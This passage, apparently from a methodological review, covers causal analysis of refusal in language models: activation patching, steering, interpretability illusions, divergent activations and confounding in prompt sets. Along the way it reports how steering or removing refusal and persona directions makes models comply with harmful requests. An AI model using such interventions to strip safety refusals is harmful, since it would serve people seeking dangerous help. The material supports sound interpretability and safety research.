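At Δ = 1 the patch makes the harmful prompt score like the harmless one, and at Δ = 0 it has no effect. A negative Δ means the patch strengthened the refusal, so the component's usual output on harmful prompts was weakening it. Patches to the residual stream had their largest effects in late layers in all the models. The researchers take this as evidence that late layers carry out the refusal, but the effects would peak near the end even if they didn't.

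Their results for separate heads and MLPs are more informative:

| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | MLP in layer 31: +0.90 | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components between +0.24 and +0.47 | MLP in layer 39: −0.44; MLP in layer 37: +0.25 | All tested components between +0.24 and +0.47 |
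| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in top layers promote refusal | MLP in layer 31: −0.36 | MLP in layer 32: +0.48 |

Training evidently changes which components matter. The same head in Llama, for example, had an effect of −0.33 after plain imitation, −0.20 after imitation with reasoning and −0.15 after preference training. The training method alone may not explain such differences, since the preference-trained models learned from 11,179 prompts and the others from 20,000.

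The values of Δ can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. In each of two Gemma models, five MLPs and five heads had effects of at least 0.24 each, for a total of at least 2.4. The paper calls this encoding redundant, but if the components were backups for one another, replacing just one should change little.

The rankings are also more reliable for some models than for others. When the researchers resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.93 for the Gemma model trained with reasoning and only 0.39 for the one trained on preferences. Confidence intervals for the top components still excluded zero in every model. In addition, two runs of the preference-trained Gemma, with the same settings and no random sampling, disagreed on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts (7%), so an effect that depends on a few borderline prompts could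 come from numerical noise.

Exact patching is also expensive. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so testing each head on 256 pairs takes 262,144 patched runs. The researchers instead chose the five layers with the largest effects and shortlisted heads there by *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a patch as

(donor activation − recipient activation) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the score at the recipient's activation. One backward pass gives this estimate for every component at once. But the gradient describes only very small changes. If later layers in the running example ignored A until it passed 0.5, the gradient at A = 0 would be zero and so would the estimate, although a full patch would raise the refusal rate by 0.10. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign, which is why it followed them with exact patches. Those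 could correct the figures for shortlisted heads, but a head that the gradient wrongly ranked low never received an exact test.

### Choosing the token position

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined where in the prompt a patch has to go. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one. A patch before the key word cannot have any effect, because the model processes the prompt from left to right and its activations there are identical in both runs.

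In a first test on Qwen2.5-3B, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the patched model predicted the words "I'm sorry". Some patches raised this score a lot without causing a refusal, because the model began with "I'm" but continued with "happy". The researchers therefore also checked which patches produced a full refusal.

They then repeated the test on 40 pairs, patching three consecutive layers at a time. Patches at the harmful word worked at all depths. Patches at the next token worked best in the intermediate layers, and at later positions the effect weakened and moved to deeper layers. The result at the harmful word is partly trivial, because replacing the embedding of "cake" with that of "bomb" gives the model the harmful question, so a refusal shows only that the model refuses that question. The result at the next token is more interesting, although the activation there might carry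 the question's topic rather than a decision to refuse.

The largest comparison used 160 pairs and two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Hu and colleagues patched either the token after the harmful word or the last token of the prompt, in one or three layers, and also tried widening the patch from one token to three or six. With three layers and a single token in Llama, the best patch after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for the last token. With six tokens, the last-token patch was slightly better, but the prompts were short, so it also covered the token after the harmful word.

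Hu and colleagues conclude that methods that examine only the last token miss the strongest signal, and the evidence supports this for these short prompts in two small models. Refusal studies that record activations only at the end of the prompt could therefore miss a component that acts at an earlier token. The experiment shows which activations are enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not identify which heads or MLPs the model needs for refusal.

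### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes a chain of thought before it replies, a component can affect the reply directly or by changing the reasoning that the model later reads. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses.

They used steering rather than patching, shifting the model's activations by a fixed amount along a direction that separates refused from harmless prompts. The shifted activation still depends on the prompt, so the arrow from prompt to component remains. In the terms of Geiger and colleagues, the new mechanism is a function of the old one, whereas a hard intervention discards the old one. The comparison is still unconfounded, because the same prompts go through the model with and without the shift. It measures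 the effect of adding that fixed amount to whatever the model would have computed.

| Activations | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Shifted | Original | 39% |
| Shifted | None | 70% |
| Shifted | Written during the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from a shifted run | 48% |

The written reasoning is a mediator, and the experiment sets it directly. The shift has a total effect of 94 percentage points. Its direct effect, with the reasoning held at its original text, is 39 points, and its indirect effect, from changing only the reasoning, is 48. A researcher who kept the original reasoning in place would miss more than half of the total effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to 87 points, and with 100 prompts the seven-point difference from the total could be due to chance.

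The 70% is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues infer that the original reasoning counteracts the shift, since removing the reasoning raised the figure from 39%. But removing the reasoning from a model trained to reason might weaken its refusals even without the shift. The main results don't include a run with neither the reasoning nor the shift, which would measure that effect.

The 39% is the best result among the layers tried, and picking the best layer on the test prompts tends to exaggerate an effect. The scoring is also imperfect. On 50 hand-labelled replies, the safety classifier Llama Guard was right 86% of the time, while a phrase list recognised only 36% of the refusals. Neither problem easily explains a difference as large as that between 39% and 94%, but the result comes from a single model.

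### Choosing the replacement value

Geiger and colleagues list studies that replace a component's activation with zeros, random noise, or its average over a dataset. They note that some researchers call all of these activation patching, and they suggest keeping the term "interchange intervention" for replacements that come from another input.

Replacing a component's activation with zero or its average may give it a value it never produces. The average of A over the 1,000 prompts in the running example is 0.5, but the component only ever outputs 0 or 1. Inserting 0.5 has the same effect as turning the component on if later layers respond to any value above 0.4, but the same effect as turning it off if they respond only to values above 0.6. Similarly, zero is an extreme value rather than a neutral one for a component whose outputs normally range from 2 to 5. When Geiger and colleagues match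 a network to an algorithm, values that no input produces have no counterpart in the algorithm, so an experiment that inserts such values cannot test the match.

A donor's activation has occurred in a real run, but patching combines it with the recipient's bypass, and that combination may be new. Some novelty is unavoidable because the back-door adjustment failed for lack of a run of the same prompt with a different activation, and patching succeeds by creating one. It is unclear whether later layers process the new combination as they process ordinary ones.

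Suppose the running example's network contains one more unit, which adds 0.1 to the probability of a refusal whenever the component is on but the wording is plain. That combination never occurs on an ordinary prompt, so the records stay the same. Half of the prompts are plainly worded, so setting A = 1 everywhere now gives a refusal rate of 0.60 instead of 0.55, and the measured effect rises from 0.10 to 0.15. This is the correct effect of the intervention in this network, but a third of it comes from the added unit, which has no effect on ordinary prompts, so 0.15 overstates the component's part in ordinary refusals.

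### Directions that borrow their effect

The problem can be worse when researchers patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a unit vector, patching along v changes the recipient's activation h_R to

h_R + (h_D·v − h_R·v) v,

where h_D is the donor's activation. Makelov and colleagues show that this can produce a large effect even if the component plays no part in the behaviour.

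v can change the answer only if its value differs between donor and recipient and it affects later layers. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One, called *disconnected*, differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other, called *dormant*, would affect later layers if it changed, but it hardly varies between prompts.

A component with two outputs is enough to show this. The first output is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every prompt, and the probability of a refusal is 0.1 plus 0.6 times this output. The activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the component has no influence on refusals on ordinary prompts. Suppose we patch from a harmful donor into a harmless recipient along v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of their activations onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds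 √2 × v = (1, 1), and the recipient's activation becomes (0, 1). The probability of a refusal rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Patching either output alone, or the whole component, leaves it at 0.1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives away a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. To find where the model keeps track of which name came first, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so values above 100% mean the model typically came to prefer the wrong one.

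| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated about 70% of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the same removal left over 90% of the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the method can find an effective direction in an untrained layer.

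Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs. An MLP's hidden layer typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream, so the matrix that maps it back to the stream must send many directions to zero. Those directions can still carry information about the prompt, because the MLP takes its input from the stream. Other directions can produce almost any output, including outputs that the MLP never normally adds. They saw the same illusion in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when they patched facts about landmarks and other subjects. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch.

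A direction can have a disconnected part and still have a real effect. Suppose the two-output component's activations were instead (1, 1) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones. Later layers would still ignore the first output, so half of v's squared length would be disconnected. But the second output would now vary with the prompt, and patching along v, patching the second output alone, and patching the whole component would each raise the probability of a refusal by 0.6. The evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 was that it lost most of its effect, not that part of it was disconnected.

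### How far patched activations stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat the illusion as one case of a wider problem. They call an activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range the model produces naturally, and they show that patching part of an activation easily creates one. Suppose a component's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Some pair of prompts will produce a divergent activation in this way unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

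Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods: shifting activations by the difference between two averages, rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. One of these examples was in the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' recommendation does not always prevent divergence.

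Divergence is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, or if the activation stays on the same side of every boundary that matters for the answer. It is harmful if it activates a route that ordinary prompts leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

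u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network sorts inputs into two classes, treated here as refusing (if the units add up to more than zero) and answering (if they do not). Refused prompts produce the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Answered prompts produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), with totals of zero. Unit u₃ is inactive on all four inputs.

The difference between the two classes' averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now refuses with a total of 0.5. The whole total comes from u₃, which plays no part in any natural refusal, even though the result looks like a successful test of the direction. Steering of the kind Yang and colleagues used also adds a difference between averages, so a high success rate there does not show that the model normally refuses by the same mechanism.

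Inserting an average can also mislead in this network. The average of the two refused inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this input, so the network does not refuse it, even though it refuses both original inputs.

A divergent activation may also have effects that don't appear on the test prompts. Grant and colleagues added a layer with an extra input, representing context, and a third possible output. After the intervention, the network gave the expected answer when the context input was below 0.75, but switched to the third output above that. Without the intervention, the third output never appeared for context values below 1.

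Their remedy is to penalise divergence while training the direction. For each patch, they average natural activations from cases with the properties that the patched activation is supposed to have, then penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, training only on a version of the penalty cut the measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used in training.

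This is a partial solution. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that they tested the modified penalty only in simple settings. The penalty's target is also an average, and in their own small network an average can behave unlike any of the activations averaged.

### Checks on a patching result

Each of these faults leaves a trace that a researcher can look for:

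| Possible fault | Check | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The code alters more than the component | Replace the activation with the recipient's own | The answer changes |
| The score reflects an opening phrase | Read or judge the full replies | The score moves but the replies still help |
| A direction borrows its effect | Remove the part that later layers ignore, and separately patch the whole component | The effect mostly disappears |
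| The patched state activates a silent route | Compare patched activations, and the units they activate, with those on ordinary prompts of the intended kind | Units respond that are otherwise silent |
| The effect depends on context | Repeat the patch with other prompts and surrounding text | The effect changes or new behaviour appears |

The first check takes one extra run per prompt and can expose serious errors. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* followed up its patching results by steering head 25 in Llama. Even at a steering strength of zero, the model just repeated the question. Adding zero to an activation should change nothing, so the code must have interfered with the run in some other way. The paper rightly treats the steering results for that head as unusable.

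The third check is exact for directions in an MLP's hidden layer, because the matrix that maps that layer back to the residual stream shows which directions have no effect on the rest of the network. No single matrix shows this for directions in the residual stream, because many later heads and MLPs read from it. Makelov and colleagues used the matrices of the few heads they already knew were involved in their task. A refusal study would first have to find the equivalent heads.

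The last check can never be complete because, as Grant and colleagues point out, ruling out hidden effects would mean testing every possible context. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions diverge and test them in varied contexts. In a refusal study, those contexts would include recipients outside the set used to choose the component, such as harmless questions that contain alarming words.

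## Choosing donor prompts so that the concept is not confounded

Patching measures the effect of replacing an activation, but it does not identify which property of the donor prompt produced that effect. "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" is harmful, but it is also a short question about an animal and contains an alarming word, and a component's activation may reflect any of these properties. If copying the activation into another run causes a refusal, the researcher can attribute the refusal to the activation, but needs to know how the donor prompts differ before attributing it to harmfulness.

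### A component that carries two properties

The component in the running example responded only to wording. Replace it with one whose output has two parts. The first, carried harm, is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is not. The second, carried wording, is 1 if the prompt is alarmingly worded and 0 if it is plain. The bypass also carries the harmfulness of the recipient, and

P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.3 × carried harm + 0.2 × carried wording + 0.3 × harm by the bypass.

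Using the same 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws one group of donors from the 500 harmful prompts and another from the 500 harmless ones, then puts each donor's activation into a recipient drawn at random from all 1,000. Half of the recipients are harmful, so the bypass adds 0.15 on average whichever donor the activation came from.

| Donor prompts | Number | Carried harm | Carried wording | Refusal rate |
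|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Harmful, plain | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Harmless, alarming | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Harmless, plain | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.71 with harmful donors and 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.29 with harmless ones. Carried harm accounts for only 0.30 of the 0.42 difference. The other 0.12 comes from wording. Alarming wording raises the refusal rate by 0.2, and 80% of the harmful donors are alarmingly worded, compared with 20% of the harmless ones, so wording adds 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12.

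The 0.42 correctly measures the effect of replacing activations from typical harmless prompts with activations from typical harmful ones. But it overstates the effect of harmfulness itself, and using more donors or recipients of the same kind would not bring it closer to 0.30.

### Adjusting for the donor's wording

The cause of interest is now a property of the donor prompt. People with harmful purposes tend to write prompts that are both harmful and alarmingly worded, so purpose is a common cause of the two properties:

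harmfulness ← purpose → wording → activation → answer

Conditioning on wording blocks this back-door path, so the researcher can use the back-door adjustment. Half of the donors are alarmingly worded, so the adjusted refusal rates are 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.65 for harmful donors and 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.35 for harmless ones. Their difference is 0.30, the correct answer.

Positivity holds here because both kinds of wording include harmful and harmless donors, whereas it did not hold for recorded activations. The researcher chose the recipients independently of the donors, so the bypass does not cause confounding, and nobody has to know what it carries.

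The researcher has to know which properties the component carries. Suppose it also carries format, and adds another 0.1 to the probability of refusal when the donor is an instruction rather than a question. If 90% of the harmful donors and 50% of the harmless ones are instructions, whatever their wording, then adjusting for wording alone gives an estimate of 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is 0.04 too high. Length, topic and language could each add a similar error.

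Wording could be a consequence of harmfulness rather than a confounder, because some requests are hard to make without alarming words. Then 0.42 would be the total effect of the donor's harmfulness, and 0.30 the part that does not depend on wording. Either way, a claim that the component carries harmfulness rather than alarming vocabulary must rest on the 0.30.

### Matched pairs and crossed sets

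The estimate depends on how the researcher chooses the donors:

| Choice of donors | Harmful donors | Harmless donors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the 1,000 prompts | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| The same, averaged within each kind of wording | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Crossed set with 250 prompts of each kind | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Pairs that swap an alarming word for a plain one | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
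| Pairs that keep the alarming word | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Stratifying, or averaging within groups, works with whatever prompts are available, but the rare combinations limit its precision. If the researcher uses each of the 1,000 donors once and samples one reply, the standard error is about 0.038. A crossed set contains equal numbers of all four combinations, which lowers the standard error to about 0.029 for the same number of runs. It also makes harmfulness and wording independent among the donors, so the unadjusted difference between the averages is correct. The same runs show that wording has an effect of 0.20, and that harmfulness has the same effect whether the wording is alarming or plain.

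The mixed combinations take more work to collect. For harmless, alarming donors, a researcher could use tasks that provoke over-refusal, such as translating sensitive phrases or judging the sentiment of an inflammatory text (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026). For harmful, plain donors, the researcher can paraphrase harmful requests in neutral language.

*PatchBench* (2026) has a ready-made scheme of this sort. It starts from a harmful prompt that a model failed to refuse and generates 29 neighbours, which test whether a patch that repairs the failure also works on similar prompts without causing needless refusals. Nineteen neighbours keep the harmful intent but change the surface: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. Five keep the structure of the request but make it benign, and five use its harmful words in a benign context.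 A researcher who used these sets as donors would still have to check the wording, because a paraphrase can keep the alarming words along with the intent. *PatchBench* used manual review of only about 50 of the generated neighbourhoods before settling on its template.

Minimal pairs change as little as possible between the two donors. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), for example, pairs the benign prompt "Write three adjectives that describe a day" with harmful variants in different categories, which keeps the syntax and complexity roughly constant. This removes most confounding by length and format. But the smallest edit that makes a prompt harmful often introduces an alarming word, as in Hu and colleagues' pairs about making a bomb or a cake. In the running example, such pairs compare harmful, alarming donors with harmless, plain ones and give an estimate of 0.50. This is further from the truth than the 0.42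 from unmatched donors, because the wording now changes in every pair.

Pairs that keep the alarming word avoid this problem. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a witness?" both contain "kill", but one is about computing and the other about crime, so topic changes along with harmfulness. No single kind of pair holds everything else constant. Similar estimates from pairs with different weaknesses are better evidence that harmfulness is responsible than similar estimates from many pairs of one kind.

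### Properties that never vary apart

A puzzle from 2025 shows how an experiment can mislead when two properties always occur together. A small model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to X₃ and X₂ to X₄, then copies X₃ to its output, X₅, so the output depends only on X₁. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so that the model receives only (0, 0) or (1, 1).

Suppose we hypothesize that the model copies its input to an intermediate variable and then to the output, and we match the input to X₂, the intermediate variable to X₃ and the output to X₅. This account has the wrong input, since on (1, 0) it predicts an output of 0 and the model gives 1. It still passes every test, because it predicts X₃ and X₅ correctly for both tested inputs, and overwriting X₃ changes the output as predicted.

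If a researcher removed the 200 mixed prompts from the running example to keep only the 800 clear cases, harmfulness would also be completely confounded with alarming wording, since all the alarming prompts left would be harmful and all the plain ones harmless. With donors from these 800, the difference is 0.50, and harmfulness could account for all, some or none of it. Stratifying by wording would not help, because no stratum would contain both harmful and harmless donors.

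One response is to limit the account to prompts in which harmfulness and wording agree. This prevents wrong predictions about other prompts, but to learn which property the component carries, we need prompts in which the two differ. For some pairs of properties, such prompts may not exist. For example, a request for help making a nerve agent is always about weapons, so we cannot separate its harmfulness from its topic.

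### Prompt sets that differ in nearly everything

Much of the research on refusal inside language models builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's residual stream activations over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, intervening on this one direction changed whether the model refused. Later papers often call it "the refusal direction", and some treat it as the model's representation of harmfulness.

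Averaging over many prompts does not remove the confounding. Suppose the component's output in the running example is the vector

h = harm × u + wording × w.

The average over the harmful prompts is u + 0.8w and the average over the harmless ones is 0.2w, so their difference is u + 0.6w. Adding this vector to the component's output raises the probability of refusal by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, the same wrong figure as before. With a crossed set of prompts, the difference would be u alone and the effect would be 0.30.

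Real prompt sets differ in more than wording. According to *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), Arditi and colleagues pooled their harmful prompts from several safety datasets. *COSMIC* (2025), another paper on finding refusal directions, prints samples from its prompt sets. The harmful ones include "Write a guide on how to create and distribute malware" and "Teach someone how to engage in cyberbullying". The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and include "Give 3 examples of animals with hollow bones" and "Name five factors that influence learning". The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and the kind of text requested, so the difference between their average activations includes whatever the model encodes about each of these.

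Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that a classifier that only counted words and short phrases could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 100% accuracy, and mostly above 95%. Probes trained on the models' activations scored at least 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but did much worse on prompts from other datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, recognised as harmful only 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench, another harmful dataset.

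Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something benign while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. After GPT-4o rephrased the same benign requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had evidently relied on how the harmful datasets phrase their instructions. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain violent words.

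Some of the rewritten prompts may have confused a probe simply because they were strange. The instructions to GPT-4o called for words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". But the improvement after paraphrasing would be hard to explain if the probes had learned harmfulness.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to extract it, because the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts were harmful. That may well be true, but this test used the original datasets, in which the wording also indicates which prompts are harmful. Asking the same question about the rewritten prompts would have been more informative.

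This is consistent with the finding, from interventions, that the direction affects refusals. But it means that a large effect is not evidence that the direction represents harmfulness.

### Sorting prompts by the model's response

Harmfulness and refusal seldom vary independently, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by also collecting harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that chat models add.

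At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful prompts closer to refused harmful ones and refused harmless prompts closer to accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that harmfulness and refusal separate in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families.

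Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." For a request about making a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

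In the example of a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added it answers "No", which amounts to denying that a bomb could cause harm. A direction that promotes negative or declining words would have this effect, while one that represented harmfulness should not. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the direction may be shallow and produce the words of a refusal without representing a decision to decline.

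This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the first represents harmfulness, because Zhao and colleagues sorted their prompts by harmfulness and response but not by wording. A direction for alarming wording might also push the model towards answering "Certainly" when someone asks whether a request could cause harm.

Sorting prompts by response can even create a difference in wording between the groups. In the running example, the model refuses an ordinary prompt with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × harmful + 0.2 × alarming. Among the 500 harmless prompts, it refuses 30 of the 100 alarming ones and 40 of the 400 plain ones. Alarming prompts therefore make up 43% of the refused harmless prompts but only 16% of the accepted ones (70 of 430). A direction computed from refused and accepted prompts would contain some of w, even if the component's wording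 part had no influence on the answer and the bypass supplied the 0.2.

The same arithmetic supports Zhao and colleagues on one point, that the activation at the end of the instruction reflects more than alarming wording. If refused harmless prompts tend to be the alarming ones, an activation that reflected only alarming wording should have placed them nearer to the harmful prompts, but they were nearer to the harmless ones. A detector based on these activations in Qwen2 also recognised 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive argument, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, so the signal seems to survive a good deal of rewording.

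*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sorts prompts by response within a narrower pool of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. It generates 25 replies to each, then compares prompts for which at least 80% of the replies were clear refusals with prompts for which at least 80% were clearly compliant. Neither group consists of general instructions like Alpaca's, which removes the crudest differences in topic and style. But any property that makes a refusal more likely will still be more common in the refused group, whether or not that property is related to the component under study.

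### Holding the topic fixed

Topic could also explain why different kinds of refusal appear to have different directions. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions for refusals on grounds such as safety, missing information or lack of a capability. They computed each from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. They conclude that there is no single refusal direction.

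Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of benign prompts, and each of these ten runs from the benign average to the average for one kind of refusal. If the benign average and two refusal averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The shared starting point alone would produce about the typical similarity, so that similarity does not show that the directions have a refusal signal in common. The grouping is more informative, because a shared starting point does not explain why directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for missing information or capability.

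To check whether topic explains the differences between directions, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that called for non-compliance, then merged the labels into 18 domains. The largest domain, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts. Politics and law occurred in all eleven categories, and technology and health each occurred in ten. They infer that topic alone cannot account for the differences.

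Overlap of this kind makes an adjustment possible, but the adjustment is still needed. In the running example, alarming wording occurs among both harmful and harmless donors, but in different proportions, so it still adds 0.12 to the estimate. A direct test would be to weight the prompts so that every category had the same mix of domains, recompute the directions and check whether they still differed.

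Joad and colleagues also ran an experiment that held topic fixed. A language model rewrote each of the 32 prompts behind a direction so that the subject stayed the same but the request invited a different kind of refusal. They computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts, added it to Gemma-2-9B's activations on 50 harmful prompts, and counted how many replies gave the new reason for refusing:

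| Rewriting | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Capability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | 26 | 30 |

The first result is large, and the topic of the prompts cannot explain it. The increases of four to seven replies in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. Joad and colleagues compared the steered replies with unsteered ones, not with replies steered along the original direction, so steering itself, regardless of direction, may have caused some of the changes. Rewriting a request as one the model is unable to fulfil must also change the request's vocabulary and perhaps its length.

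The directions differed much less in how often they caused a refusal. At the strength used in the main comparison, each of the eleven made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. These high rates left little room for differences to appear, and the directions were easier to tell apart at moderate strengths. Joad and colleagues say they use these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish causal mediation.

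### Holding the request fixed

Using the same requests in every condition removes confounding by topic. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, did this with 313 harmful prompts. They derived a persona direction from instructions that told the model to be compliant or non-compliant. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.4% of the prompts normally and 1.6% when steered towards the compliant persona. Removing the persona direction restored the rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. But 56% of the steered replies were incoherent, so the model did not answer all the prompts it stopped refusing.

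The return to 96.8% is weaker evidence because Zhong and Li removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which nearly undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later, where they also ran the random control, is a better test. This later removal gave a refusal rate of 85.9%, still far above 1.6%. The contrast was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, at 75.7% against 32.3%.

These comparisons show that the persona direction has a specific effect on refusals of a fixed set of requests, but not what the direction represents. Instructions to be compliant may affect the model's persona, but they may also bear directly on whether it should refuse. Zhong and Li argue that persona and refusal are distinct because the cosine similarity between their directions was only −0.18 in Llama. However, their refusal direction came from 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts, so it also contains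 the differences in topic and style between those sets. If the persona direction were the exact opposite of a pure refusal direction, and the unrelated differences between the prompt sets added a perpendicular vector five times as long to the refusal direction, the similarity would be −1/√26, or about −0.20. A low similarity to a confounded refusal direction therefore cannot settle whether persona and refusal overlap.

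In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) held the request fixed and changed the tone by putting a first-person emotional statement in front of each of 512 requests from four safety datasets. Human annotators and GPT-4o checked a sample to confirm that the addition had not changed the task or its level of risk. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.19% of benign requests without the statement and 21.35% with it. The first-token score G rose by 0.73. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

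The request's topic and harmfulness can't explain the increase, so this is direct evidence that wording can affect refusals. If the harmful donors were more emotional, a component that carried emotional tone could therefore show a spurious "harmfulness" effect. The emotional versions are also longer than the originals and begin with a statement about the user. Using a neutral opening sentence of the same length would separate emotion from those two differences.

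Miao and colleagues also asked whether emotion acts through the model's refusal-related features. Reversing the average shift in those features lowered the refusal rate for benign emotional requests from 21.35% to 18.75%, but a comparable change along a random direction lowered it to 19.53%. Without the random control, the first result would look like clear support for the idea that emotion acts through those features. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, adding a refusal direction and adding a random direction both raised benign refusals by 2.6 percentage points.

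### Varying harmfulness and wording separately

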